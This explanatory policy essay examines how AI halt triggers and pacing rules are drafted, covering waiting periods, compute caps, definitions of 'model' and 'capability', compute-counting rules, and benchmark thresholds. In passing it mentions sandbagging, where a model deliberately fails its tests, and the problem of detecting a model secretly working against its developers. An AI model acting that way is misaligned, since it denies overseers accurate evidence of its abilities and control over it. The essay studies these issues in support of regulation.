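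His speed limit is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a new model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the release, training or internal use of models that pose "an unacceptable risk to the public", under a well-defined administrative process. Lifland (2026) quotes and replies to both passages in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and proposes policy. In Kaplow's terms, the number of days is a rule and "unacceptable risk" is a standard.

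Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) described the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of commercial pressure on AI companies. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the offer to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near a precipice.

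The estimated delays from a waiting period are modest. Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait to delay it by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

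### The case for fixed limits

The AI Futures Project wants firmer limits and objects to relying on safety cases, which are developers' arguments that their models will not cause harm or escape control. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises an approach in which outside auditors examine a developer's safety case and the developer must halt if they find it unconvincing.

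Westover's main objection is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to show that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to make unprincipled judgements about long, confusing documents while everyone around them wanted development to continue. Dangerous development would then continue with their approval. Auditors could also favour some companies over others, and outsiders would struggle to prove it. These are Kennedy's worries about official discretion, and Westover is in effect predicting that the standard will have a high error rate.

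The project prefers limits that an auditor can check without judging danger. A *deployment lag* forbids companies from using recent models for AI research, and Westover suggests six months as a stopgap. A *compute cap* limits the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap of 15%, compared with 64% in their example of a company without a cap. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would gain about a year. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) rates caps as about equal to lags or slightly better, and the combination as better than either alone.

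Over- and under-inclusion do less harm here than with the pandemic bonds, because a cap that aims to slow the whole field does not have to pick out the dangerous model. Westover compares AI development to driving towards a cliff. A driver who plans to brake at the edge needs to know exactly where it is and how well the brakes work, which is unnecessary if the driver slows down now. Rivals can also observe a slowdown that is already happening, whereas they would have to trust a promise to slow down later.

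### The case for judgement

A fixed limit treats careful and careless companies alike. A company that spends 14% of its computing power on a reckless design complies with the cap, while one that spends 16% on a much safer design does not. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call caps and lags "imperfect proxies" for lowering risk. Ideally, they would have outside assessors enforce a maximum level of risk, perhaps a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month. Companies would then have a reason to choose a design that was safer but ten times less efficient, and they could advance faster when they had strong evidence of safety. Lifland and colleagues still rank this option last because risk assessment is subjective and therefore vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

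Companies can also evade fixed limits. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, says that limits on computing power and other inputs are easy to measure and agree on, but also fairly easy to game. The music industry could do nothing about the Rio under the 1992 Act, because no official had the power to extend the definition. A government with Amodei's blocking power could act against an unforeseen kind of model on the day it appeared.

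The blocking power need not be arbitrary, even though "unacceptable risk" is vague. A defined process could require the government to publish its reasons and treat similar models alike, and each published decision would make the next one easier to predict. Evaluators inside the companies would give officials facts independent of the developer's argument. These measures would reduce the room for favouritism, though they would not supply the missing science.

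Lifland writes that, given the present state of risk assessment, contested judgements about blocking models "seem intractable to avoid". He still supports the power to block them, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. Westover thinks a competent organisation would ideally decide continually how much AI research should go ahead, but he does not believe that people could agree on this or write it into law.

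Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much to slow down and what to do first. Amodei's waiting period and Westover's six-month lag are the same kind of rule with different numbers. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, while Lifland wants one as soon as possible.

The AI Futures Project would start with crude limits while developing a science of risk assessment. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommended roughly the reverse in *From Principles to Rules*. They wanted regulators to begin with broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe and secure, watch closely how companies complied, and move towards specific rules as knowledge grew. They argued that detailed rules written too early would go out of date and encourage companies to tick boxes.

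Both plans are based on the premise that people understand the risks poorly. They differ on whether a regulator who cannot yet write good detailed rules can still recognise when a company's precautions are inadequate. Schuett and colleagues assumed that the regulator can, and said that a heavier reliance on rules might be preferable if this or their other assumptions failed. The assumption is plausible for ordinary precautions such as securing a model's weights. It is much less plausible for detecting whether a model is secretly working against its developers, where Westover expects auditors to fail. A crude limit such as a six-month lag also requires less understanding than the detailed rules Schuett and colleagues had in mind, so their warning about premature detail applies less to the lag than to a list of required tests.

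### Standards inside the rules

Several of the fixed limits depend on a standard. Amodei's 60-day period is exact, but it applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", and someone has to decide which models qualify. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) sets out a similar proposal in much more detail. The developer would file a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint with an auditor and could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The filing would settle when the wait began, but the rule covers a family of models only once one of them is "substantially more capable" than the last model to complete its wait. The proposal partly compensates for this by penalising a developer that wrongly claims to fall outside the rule.

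The compute cap contains a standard. Auditors may be able to count a company's total computing power, but they must also judge which of its projects improve capabilities. Larsen and Dean count any work with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They admit that such work is hard to define crisply and that there are many edge cases. Research into why a model makes mistakes, for example, may help people both to control the model and to improve it. On their website of the same title (2026), Dean and Larsen warn that companies could misclassify such work without deliberate deception, and estimate that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%.

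OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has made a proposal that combines a rule with a standard. Developers would agree on "common limits" based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone", according to the proposal as quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026). The limit would be a number, but somebody would have to decide when the milestone had been reached.

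Even the number may need judgement to protect it from gaming. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a very capable model trained never to use the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, and so would never reach the limit. An auditor would notice this, but with subtler changes to training it may be unclear what counts as gaming. They still think a concrete number is harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that the measure does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training.

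Drafters can replace some of these standards with rules that fit their purpose less well. Westover's lag applies to every recent model, so nobody has to decide whether a model is significantly more capable than the last one, but it also delays models that are no better than their predecessors. Someone must still decide what counts as using a model for AI research, such as whether it includes an engineer at an AI company asking a new model to tidy a spreadsheet of experimental results. The proposal by annawang avoids that question by forbidding all internal use except safety testing, but this also keeps the new model from the company's accountants.

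## The general words in AI triggers: "model" and "capability"

Waiting periods, deployment lags and company thresholds all apply to a *model*, and most halt triggers depend on what that model *can* do. Engineers use both words every day without confusion because little in their work depends on whether last month's program and today's are the same model, but under a halt trigger a great deal depends on it. The specimen trigger uses both words and also compares the model with "a skilled AI researcher". Most of the doubts these terms raise come from ambiguity or vagueness, and only a few come from open texture.

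### A set of weights or a line of development

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) had to define a model before they could discuss what one can do. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, they identify a language model with its weights and architecture. Together these make up a mathematical function that takes in a piece of text and scores every possible next fragment. Other software prepares the text and uses the scores to pick a fragment. Commercial products add hidden instructions, content filters and connections to other programs. Harding and Sharadin treat the other software and these additions as background conditions, like the lighting in a room where an expert examines a vase.

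They call this boundary largely a convention. On their view, a feature belongs to the model to the extent that it stays the same in every evaluation. They think it appropriate to call software a new model if it chains many uses of a model together in complex ways.

Their convention suits a tester who compares finished models, but not the specimen trigger, because training changes the weights at every step. If different weights make a different model, no model is trained for more than one step, and there is no ongoing training of "the model" to stop. The trigger makes sense only if "model" means something that persists while its weights change, such as a named development project. The word is ambiguous because engineers use it in both senses, and a drafter can state which one applies.

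The drafter must then say where the project ends. A developer whose model meets the trigger could copy the weights, rename the copy and keep training it. It could also train a fresh model to imitate the halted one's output (distillation). The new model would share no weights with the old one but might have most of its abilities. A sentence extending the halt to any model trained from the halted model's weights or output would cover both cases. But much of the text on the internet now comes from AI models, so a ban on using a model's output could cover almost every later model, including those of rivals who never meant to copy it.

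Product names do not mark the boundary. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on the same day in November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated Astra High for self-improvement and Sol lower.

### When a modification makes a new model

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, so the EU had to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, this happens if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25.

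The guidelines treat the original developer differently. A model begins with its first large training run and remains the same model whatever its developer does to it afterwards. The same fine-tuning can therefore create a new model when a customer does it but not when the developer does. This is reasonable for a rule that assigns duties, but it makes the rule a poor guide to how much a model has changed.

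How much modification makes a new model is a question of degree, so the term "new model" is vague, and setting a fraction gives it a cutoff. A third is probably too high for a halt trigger. The model that finished two research projects before fine-tuning, and all forty after a week of it, would have been modified with far less than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Judged by the fraction alone, it would still be the same model, and a developer could argue that the earlier finding that it was below the threshold still applied.

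California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used a fixed amount instead. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that fine-tuning a covered model would have created another covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. For an original model trained with 10^26 operations, that compute threshold is 30% of the original training compute, close to the European 33%. For one trained with 10^27, it is 3%.

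Companies leave more of this to judgement. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in the version dated April 2026, a model with "non-material" fine-tuning, tools or agent software keeps the underlying model's risk rating, even if the change makes it more capable in a dangerous field. Meta lists changes that may matter, such as new tools, but gives no cutoff for "material". OpenAI's framework covers updates and distilled models with unexpectedly significant gains in capability. That wording is also vague, but OpenAI's internal safety group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model.

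### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down by producing infinite speeds. Solving it was plainly the work of a skilled researcher, though in mathematics. It is less plain who or what had the ability. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) credits an internal model. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits mathematicians at OpenAI, who directed a group of agents. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an internal "system" and describes how it worked:

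1. On 1 September, staff set agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group.
2. Staff asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down.
3. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution.
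4. When a further trained version of the model became available, staff switched the agents to it.
5. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.
6. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first launch. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, took another 17 hours to put it into a form that a proof-checking program could verify.

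No single set of weights did this, because the agents changed weights partway through. The new weights came from the same line of development, but one agent running the model would have needed far longer. If 10,000 agents worked for all 88 hours, they worked 880,000 hours in total, or about a hundred years for one agent. A single agent would also have had no other agents to communicate with, whereas these agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem.

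The group is a better candidate, since a group can do things that none of its members can do alone. But the group also had help from Codex, and from people who decided which problem looked promising and when to share ideas. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do *using* it. On a strict reading, OpenAI's staff could solve Navier–Stokes using the model, but the model itself could not. A developer could then avoid almost any trigger by having an employee make a few of the decisions. On a loose reading, the whole company had the ability, but companies could do research before they had any AI.

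A drafter who fears that AI will speed up AI research would want to know how much the people contributed. Running the agents again without the people could show this, but it might cost as much as the first attempt, which OpenAI executives put in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios. Better wording would not remove this doubt, because it is about the facts.

The group of agents would have been a case of open texture for someone drafting a trigger in 2020. People had not needed to decide whether thousands of communicating copies were one model, and their use of the word did not settle the question. Now that the case is familiar, a drafter can write "a model, or any number of copies working together with tools", and set a limit on the number or the cost. One branch of OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity threshold settles part of the question by referring to a "tool-augmented model". When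 OpenAI announced in September that Astra met the threshold, it described what the model could do "with the right tools and access". A group that mixed models from three companies would raise a new doubt, because the trigger does not settle whose training would have to stop.

### "Can": once, reliably or with help

Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores every question and picks each fragment of its answer at random. It could print a correct proof of any theorem by luck, but nobody would say that it can prove theorems. Having an ability therefore takes some reliability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how models learn to reason, similarly separates ability from "lucky guesses" by requiring a minimum chance of success on a task within a given computing budget. A single failure also proves little. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability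 Enhancement* (2026) points out that a model may fail one test item because of an unlucky run, an ambiguous question or a marking error.

How reliable a model must be is also vague, and the right cutoff depends on the consequences of a failure. As a first test for cybersecurity, Meta gives a model ten attempts at simple hacking challenges and counts one success as enough. If the model's chance of at least one success reaches 75% in any category, Meta goes on to harder tests. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, which reaches 75% when *p* is about 13%. If all ten attempts had to succeed, *p* would have to be about 97% for a 75% chance of passing.

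Counting one success as enough to show a capability makes sense for hacking, because an attacker can keep trying, and for proofs, because a checking program can reject the bad ones. It suits daily laboratory work less well, because an unnoticed wrong result can mislead other research for months. A drafter may need one standard of reliability for finding ideas and another for reporting results.

Even reliable success may not show the ability testers are looking for. In one of Harding and Sharadin's examples, a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 plus 34. The model gives the right answer without adding the numbers. Likewise, a model that recites published research from its training data has not shown that it can do research.

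A harder choice is how much help a model may get when its capability is judged. Harding and Sharadin's vase expert can still recognise forgeries even if bad lighting makes him miss one. By the same reasoning, a model that fails with one set of instructions and succeeds with another had the ability all along. They think that people in machine learning generally apply this idea broadly, and say a model can do something if it reliably does it under *some* set of conditions. That is too generous, because the conditions could include instructions that contain the answer. They propose, roughly, that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and they give "tried" a technical meaning that does not assume a mind. By this definition, a model that deliberately fails its tests, which OpenAI calls sandbagging, still has the ability. But a tester who sees only a low score cannot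 tell whether the model tried.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls an ability *latent* if better instructions or direct adjustments to the model's internal activity can bring it out, and *absent* if the model needs training to acquire it. A drafter who counted only latent abilities would ignore what a model could do after a week of fine-tuning. By contrast, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used a definition, quoted in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, that included models that "could be easily modified to exhibit" dangerous abilities. That wording makes clear that what a model "can" do includes what it could do after modification, but "easily" is vague. A limit on the cost or length of the modification would reduce the vagueness.

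In its cybersecurity tests, Meta decides how much help to give a model based on who will have access to it. It tests the base model for internal use and further development, adds tools if the model will go into products, and also fine-tunes it if outsiders will be able to. The same weights may therefore reach a threshold under one release plan but not under another. This makes sense for decisions about release, but a halt trigger applies during training, before anyone knows for certain who will get the model or steal it, so its drafter has to set the amount of help in advance.

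A trigger also needs to specify the amount of computing power. OpenAI says it tests with the most capable settings and the best agent software available, but few testers could spend millions of dollars on each checkpoint. A developer that runs a small test and later puts 10,000 agents to work may find that the model can do much more than the test suggested. Unless the trigger names a computing budget, both results correctly describe what the model can do.

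### "The work of a skilled AI researcher"

"Skilled" is vague, but a drafter could replace it with a rank or a number of years' experience. "The work" is more troublesome because it might mean the separate tasks that fill a researcher's week or the whole job, including the choice of what to study. Tasks are easier to test than the whole job. Harding and Sharadin suspect that some abilities, such as making new scientific discoveries, will never suit a test fixed beforehand, because people understand them too poorly to specify what success would look like.

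The job also changes as models take over parts of it. Suppose models do all the programming in a laboratory, and its researchers only choose problems and check results. If "the work" means whatever skilled researchers do at the time, programming no longer counts, and the trigger becomes harder to meet as models improve. In the extreme case, researchers do only what models cannot, so no model ever meets the trigger.

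A drafter can prevent this by naming a year, which keeps the trigger's meaning fixed but makes the comparison harder. Researchers who have relied on AI for years would not work as they did in 2024 if they had to do without it for an experiment. New kinds of work also appear, such as directing thousands of agents. A model that is excellent at this but mediocre at everything a researcher did in 2024 would be a case of open texture, because nobody in 2024 had reason to decide whether such work was a researcher's or a manager's.

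Cost also matters. A model that does a researcher's work at a hundred times the salary will replace nobody at first, but it may be alarming if its costs are falling quickly. The specimen trigger has no cost condition, so it would apply to that model immediately. A drafter who wants the trigger to apply only once the model is affordable must include that condition.

### Four real wordings compared

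OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all have thresholds for AI that does AI research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty with a different approach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out its text. Google DeepMind's wording below comes from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

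| Source | What the AI must do | Comparison | A doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Have the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 | Vagueness: how close is "equivalent"? |
| OpenAI, Critical | Be a superhuman research scientist, or cause a new generation of models in a fifth of the usual time for several months | Progress in 2024 | Ambiguity: one model or a succession of them? |
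| Google DeepMind | Fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers who improve AI | Roughly the same total cost | Ambiguity: one team or every team? |
| Meta | Complete research tasks typical of a senior research engineer without help, or substantially speed up AI progress | Engineers at Meta; past rates of progress | Vagueness: how many tasks, and how typical? |
| Scher and colleagues | Be able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | None | Doubt about fact: no safe test could show it |

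Of the three companies, only OpenAI names a year, so its thresholds don't become harder to reach as the job changes. But its High threshold concerns a model's *impact*, and a model still in training may not have had any, in which case staff must predict what would happen if every researcher used it.

The word "model" causes a problem in the second branch of the Critical threshold. OpenAI's example of the faster pace is a new generation every four weeks. At that pace, the company would probably replace its best model several times within "several months", and no single model would have caused the whole acceleration. OpenAI would presumably count the successive models together, but the text refers to "the model". *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* adds that OpenAI has defined neither "generational improvement" nor "several months".

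Google DeepMind's wording settles the question of cost, which the specimen trigger leaves out. But it refers to a model that can automate the work of "any team", which could mean at least one team, perhaps the one with the most routine work, or every team in the company. A model could meet the first reading years before one meets the second. Replacing "any" with "at least one" or "every" would remove the ambiguity.

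Meta partly defines a substantial acceleration as models reaching the top of new public tests within six months of their release, across several fields and repeatedly over 18 months. In its original framework, Meta's instruction for a critical model was "Stop". The April 2026 version replaced this with "Develop with Mitigations", so development can continue if Meta finds the remaining risk acceptable.

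The draft treaty mostly avoids the word "model". Scher and colleagues define AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action, which would cover a group of agents as well as a single program. They would have preferred to limit training by capability, but nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before training it. The treaty therefore limits the computing power used in a training run. It treats unauthorised development beyond those limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, without requiring proof that the system could destroy humanity.

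That choice moves some of the doubt to "training run", which the draft defines as any process that optimises an AI's parameters. Ten thousand agents with fixed weights working together on a problem are not a training run, however much they achieve. The limits would restrict the training of the model they use, but not the number of copies running.

Scher and colleagues kept their definition of AI broad because a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to invent methods outside it. They accept that the definition may be too broad and that a better version would clearly exclude spellcheckers. They also give the treaty's technical body the power to pause an approved training run that shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", a phrase the body would have to interpret for itself.

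## Numerical thresholds: what a number settles and what it leaves open

A limit on computing power, like the one in the draft treaty, removes vagueness, since nobody can dispute that 1.1 × 10^26 is more than 10^26. The drafter still has to specify which operations to count. Test scores raise a similar problem, because a score depends on how the testers ran the test.

### Which operations count

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10^26. Neither law requires a halt. Developers of models above the EU threshold must test them, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents. California mainly requires developers to publish safety information and report incidents. But a drafter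 could attach a halt to either figure, and who had to stop would then depend on how the operations were counted.

SB 53 counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It does not mention the computing power used to prepare training data, which can be large if another model writes the data.

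The EU's basic counting rule is in a recital, an explanatory passage that precedes the articles of the Act. It includes methods of improving a model before release, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Synthetic data is training material that a model has produced. The details are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Developers should generally include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission thought a complete list was not feasible, because training methods vary widely and change quickly, so it gave examples:

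| What the computation does | Must the developer count it? |
|---|---|
| Adjusts the model's weights | Yes |
| Writes private training data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Writes training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Trains a "parent" model used in distillation | No |
| Trains a separate model that scores the new model's answers | No |
| Tests the finished model without improving it | No |
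| Runs experiments that help only through "lessons learnt by humans" | No |

### A model on both sides of the line

For most large language models, developers can estimate training computation as 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are mainly the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

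Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens. A larger model, with 500 billion parameters, generated 1 trillion of those tokens. Generating each token takes only two operations per parameter, because the larger model's weights do not change.

- Training the new model: 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^24 operations
- Writing the synthetic data: 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 10^24 operations
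- Both together: 1.06 × 10^25 operations

Training alone leaves the model just under the EU threshold, and generating the synthetic data takes it over. On the Commission's reading, the developer must count the extra 10^24 operations if the data is private but not if it is publicly accessible. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other data online. Two developers could therefore train identical models on identical text, and only the one that kept its data private would cross the threshold.

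The developer could therefore easily avoid the threshold by publishing its trillion tokens, although its rivals could then use them too. The guidelines do not specify whether it would have to publish them before training or could wait until it discovered that the total was too high.

The treatment of discarded samples can matter even more. If the larger model generated 10 trillion tokens and the developer kept the best tenth, generating them would take 10^25 operations and bring the total to 1.96 × 10^25. The Commission counts the rejected samples because the developer needed them to find the good ones.

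Even guidelines this detailed leave some questions open. In one form of distillation, the parent model scores the possible next tokens in existing text instead of generating new text, and the new model learns to give similar scores. If the 500-billion-parameter model scored all 8 trillion tokens, it would use another 8 × 10^24 operations. The guidelines exempt the computation used to train the parent but do not mention this scoring. Their general rule suggests that the scoring counts, since it contributes to the new model's capabilities.

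The exemption for "lessons learnt by humans" shows how open texture can affect a counting rule. In 2025 it was natural to assume that people would study the results of experiments and decide what to change. AI agents can now run experiments, read the results and rewrite the training software themselves. If no person learns anything, the exemption does not seem to apply, and the developer might have to count every experiment the agents ran. That could greatly increase the total without changing the model. The Commission could also reason that the exemption was meant for all research, whoever does it. Past usage doesn't resolve the question, because the phrase's drafters had little reason to distinguish lessons learnt by people from lessons learnt by AI agents.

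Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions conclusively. The Commission's guidelines explain how it will enforce the Act, but they do not bind developers. The recital includes synthetic data without exempting public data, so the court might reject the exemption.

Under California's statute, this model would be far below the 10^26 threshold on any of these counts. If every total were ten times as large, the developer would have to decide whether writing data is part of the "training run", which the statute does not settle.

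### Margins of error

Developers often have to estimate computation before training ends. The European Commission accepts any method that they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. For the example model, a report of 9.6 × 10^24 would be acceptable if the true figure were between about 6.7 × 10^24 and 1.25 × 10^25. If a developer reports any estimate between roughly 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, the true figure could be above or below the threshold.

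One permitted method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their maximum speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The guidelines apply it to an image generator that used 200,000 chip-hours. Assuming that the chips achieved half their maximum speed of 3 × 10^14 operations a second, the Commission calculated about 10^23 operations, the lower figure it uses to help identify general-purpose models. The unrounded result is 1.08 × 10^23. If the chips had achieved 40%, the result would have been 8.6 × 10^22, which is below 10^23.

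Better record-keeping would reduce this doubt, because the number of operations is a matter of fact. A halt trigger could require a meter on the chips or a smaller margin of error, and it could require the developer to stop when its estimate came within 30% of the limit. The developer would then stop below the number in the rule, so the drafter would need to allow for that when choosing the number.

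### Keeping the number up to date

A compute threshold also becomes a worse proxy for capability as developers learn to build stronger models with less computation. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission must amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission therefore has to judge when the number, though exact, has become outdated.

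*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. He expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

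*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes two attempts to keep the threshold in California's earlier bill, SB 1047, up to date. A version from May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as such a model did in 2024. That would have covered efficient new models, but someone would have had to choose the tests and judge the comparison. The final version dropped the comparison and exempted models that cost $100 million or less to train. This kept the bill easy to apply, but because computation keeps getting cheaper, the exemption would gradually have covered larger and more powerful models.

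### One model with two scores

A drafter who distrusts computing power as a proxy may prefer a test score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of the games. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, but Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that it did so only with a special test setup. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. If a rule had required training to stop once a model scored 90% on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra would have met that condition on one setup and missed it on the other, so someone would have had to decide which setup counted.

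ARC Prize had found an even wider gap with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Its standard setup lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to keep. The other setup, which it calls a Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at several levels of "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers:

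| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

A drafter who specified the standard setup would therefore also have to specify the effort level, because a trigger at 50% would apply at high effort but not at medium effort. Leaving that choice to the testers' budget would not be safe, because higher effort can cost less. On the standard setup, medium effort cost $48,090 and maximum effort cost $26,098, because the model solved games in fewer moves when it reasoned more.

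Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes Astra's high score to the setup, or "harness". OpenAI had taken a different view of a similar result in July, arguing in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that agents do best when they remember what they have done. Retaining GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing its long conversations tripled its score. In one game, no leading model had solved any level beyond the first on the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's settings.

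A common setup makes it easier to compare models from different companies, and a company that chooses its own setup may tune it to the test. But the two settings OpenAI described provide memory, not answers to the puzzles, and a developer could use the same settings in its own research. A drafter who wants to stop dangerous models should therefore probably count the best score from any setup that does not supply the answers. Testers would then have to search for good setups, and failing to find one would not prove that none existed.

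Constantin also reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after launch. A trigger that depends on published results needs to specify whether a developer must act on the first figure or may wait for a correction.

A halt trigger can be set at a score that no model can reach honestly. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that companies used for years to compare models. The newsletter Understanding AI estimates that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93% without cheating. A trigger at 95% would look cautious but never apply. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, although they differ greatly in ability.

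### Why harder tasks are harder to score

Time horizons avoid the fixed ceiling of a percentage score because testers can keep adding longer tasks. By METR's measurements, the time horizon of leading models has recently doubled about every four months. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), also concluded that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

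Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models have improved fastest at coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer. Research also involves choosing a direction, and it may be months before anyone knows whether the choice was good. METR therefore added more open-ended tasks. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

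METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A halt trigger could use that bar and express the result as a number, such as the share of designs that pass. But to produce that number, METR's staff would still have to judge which designs were good enough.

Long tasks are also expensive to calibrate, because testers need to know how long people take to complete them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks, at 32 hours per task, would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. The proposal to halt at a time horizon of two months would need tasks about ten times as long. Having two specialists attempt 50 of those would take around 33,000 hours, and the models might improve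 substantially before the specialists finished. METR's update included tasks with estimated human times, which are cheaper to obtain but less certain than measured ones.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how much the human times affect the results. METR normally averages the times of people who succeed and treats that average as exact. Changing this method moved the estimated doubling time by less than 10%, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the time horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

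These figures matter because a trigger applies at a particular level, whatever the trend. If time horizons double every four months, a 2.3-fold error equals almost five months of progress. A trigger set at a two-month time horizon could therefore apply nearly five months too early or too late. Counting failed human attempts would by itself bring the halt forward by about six to ten weeks.

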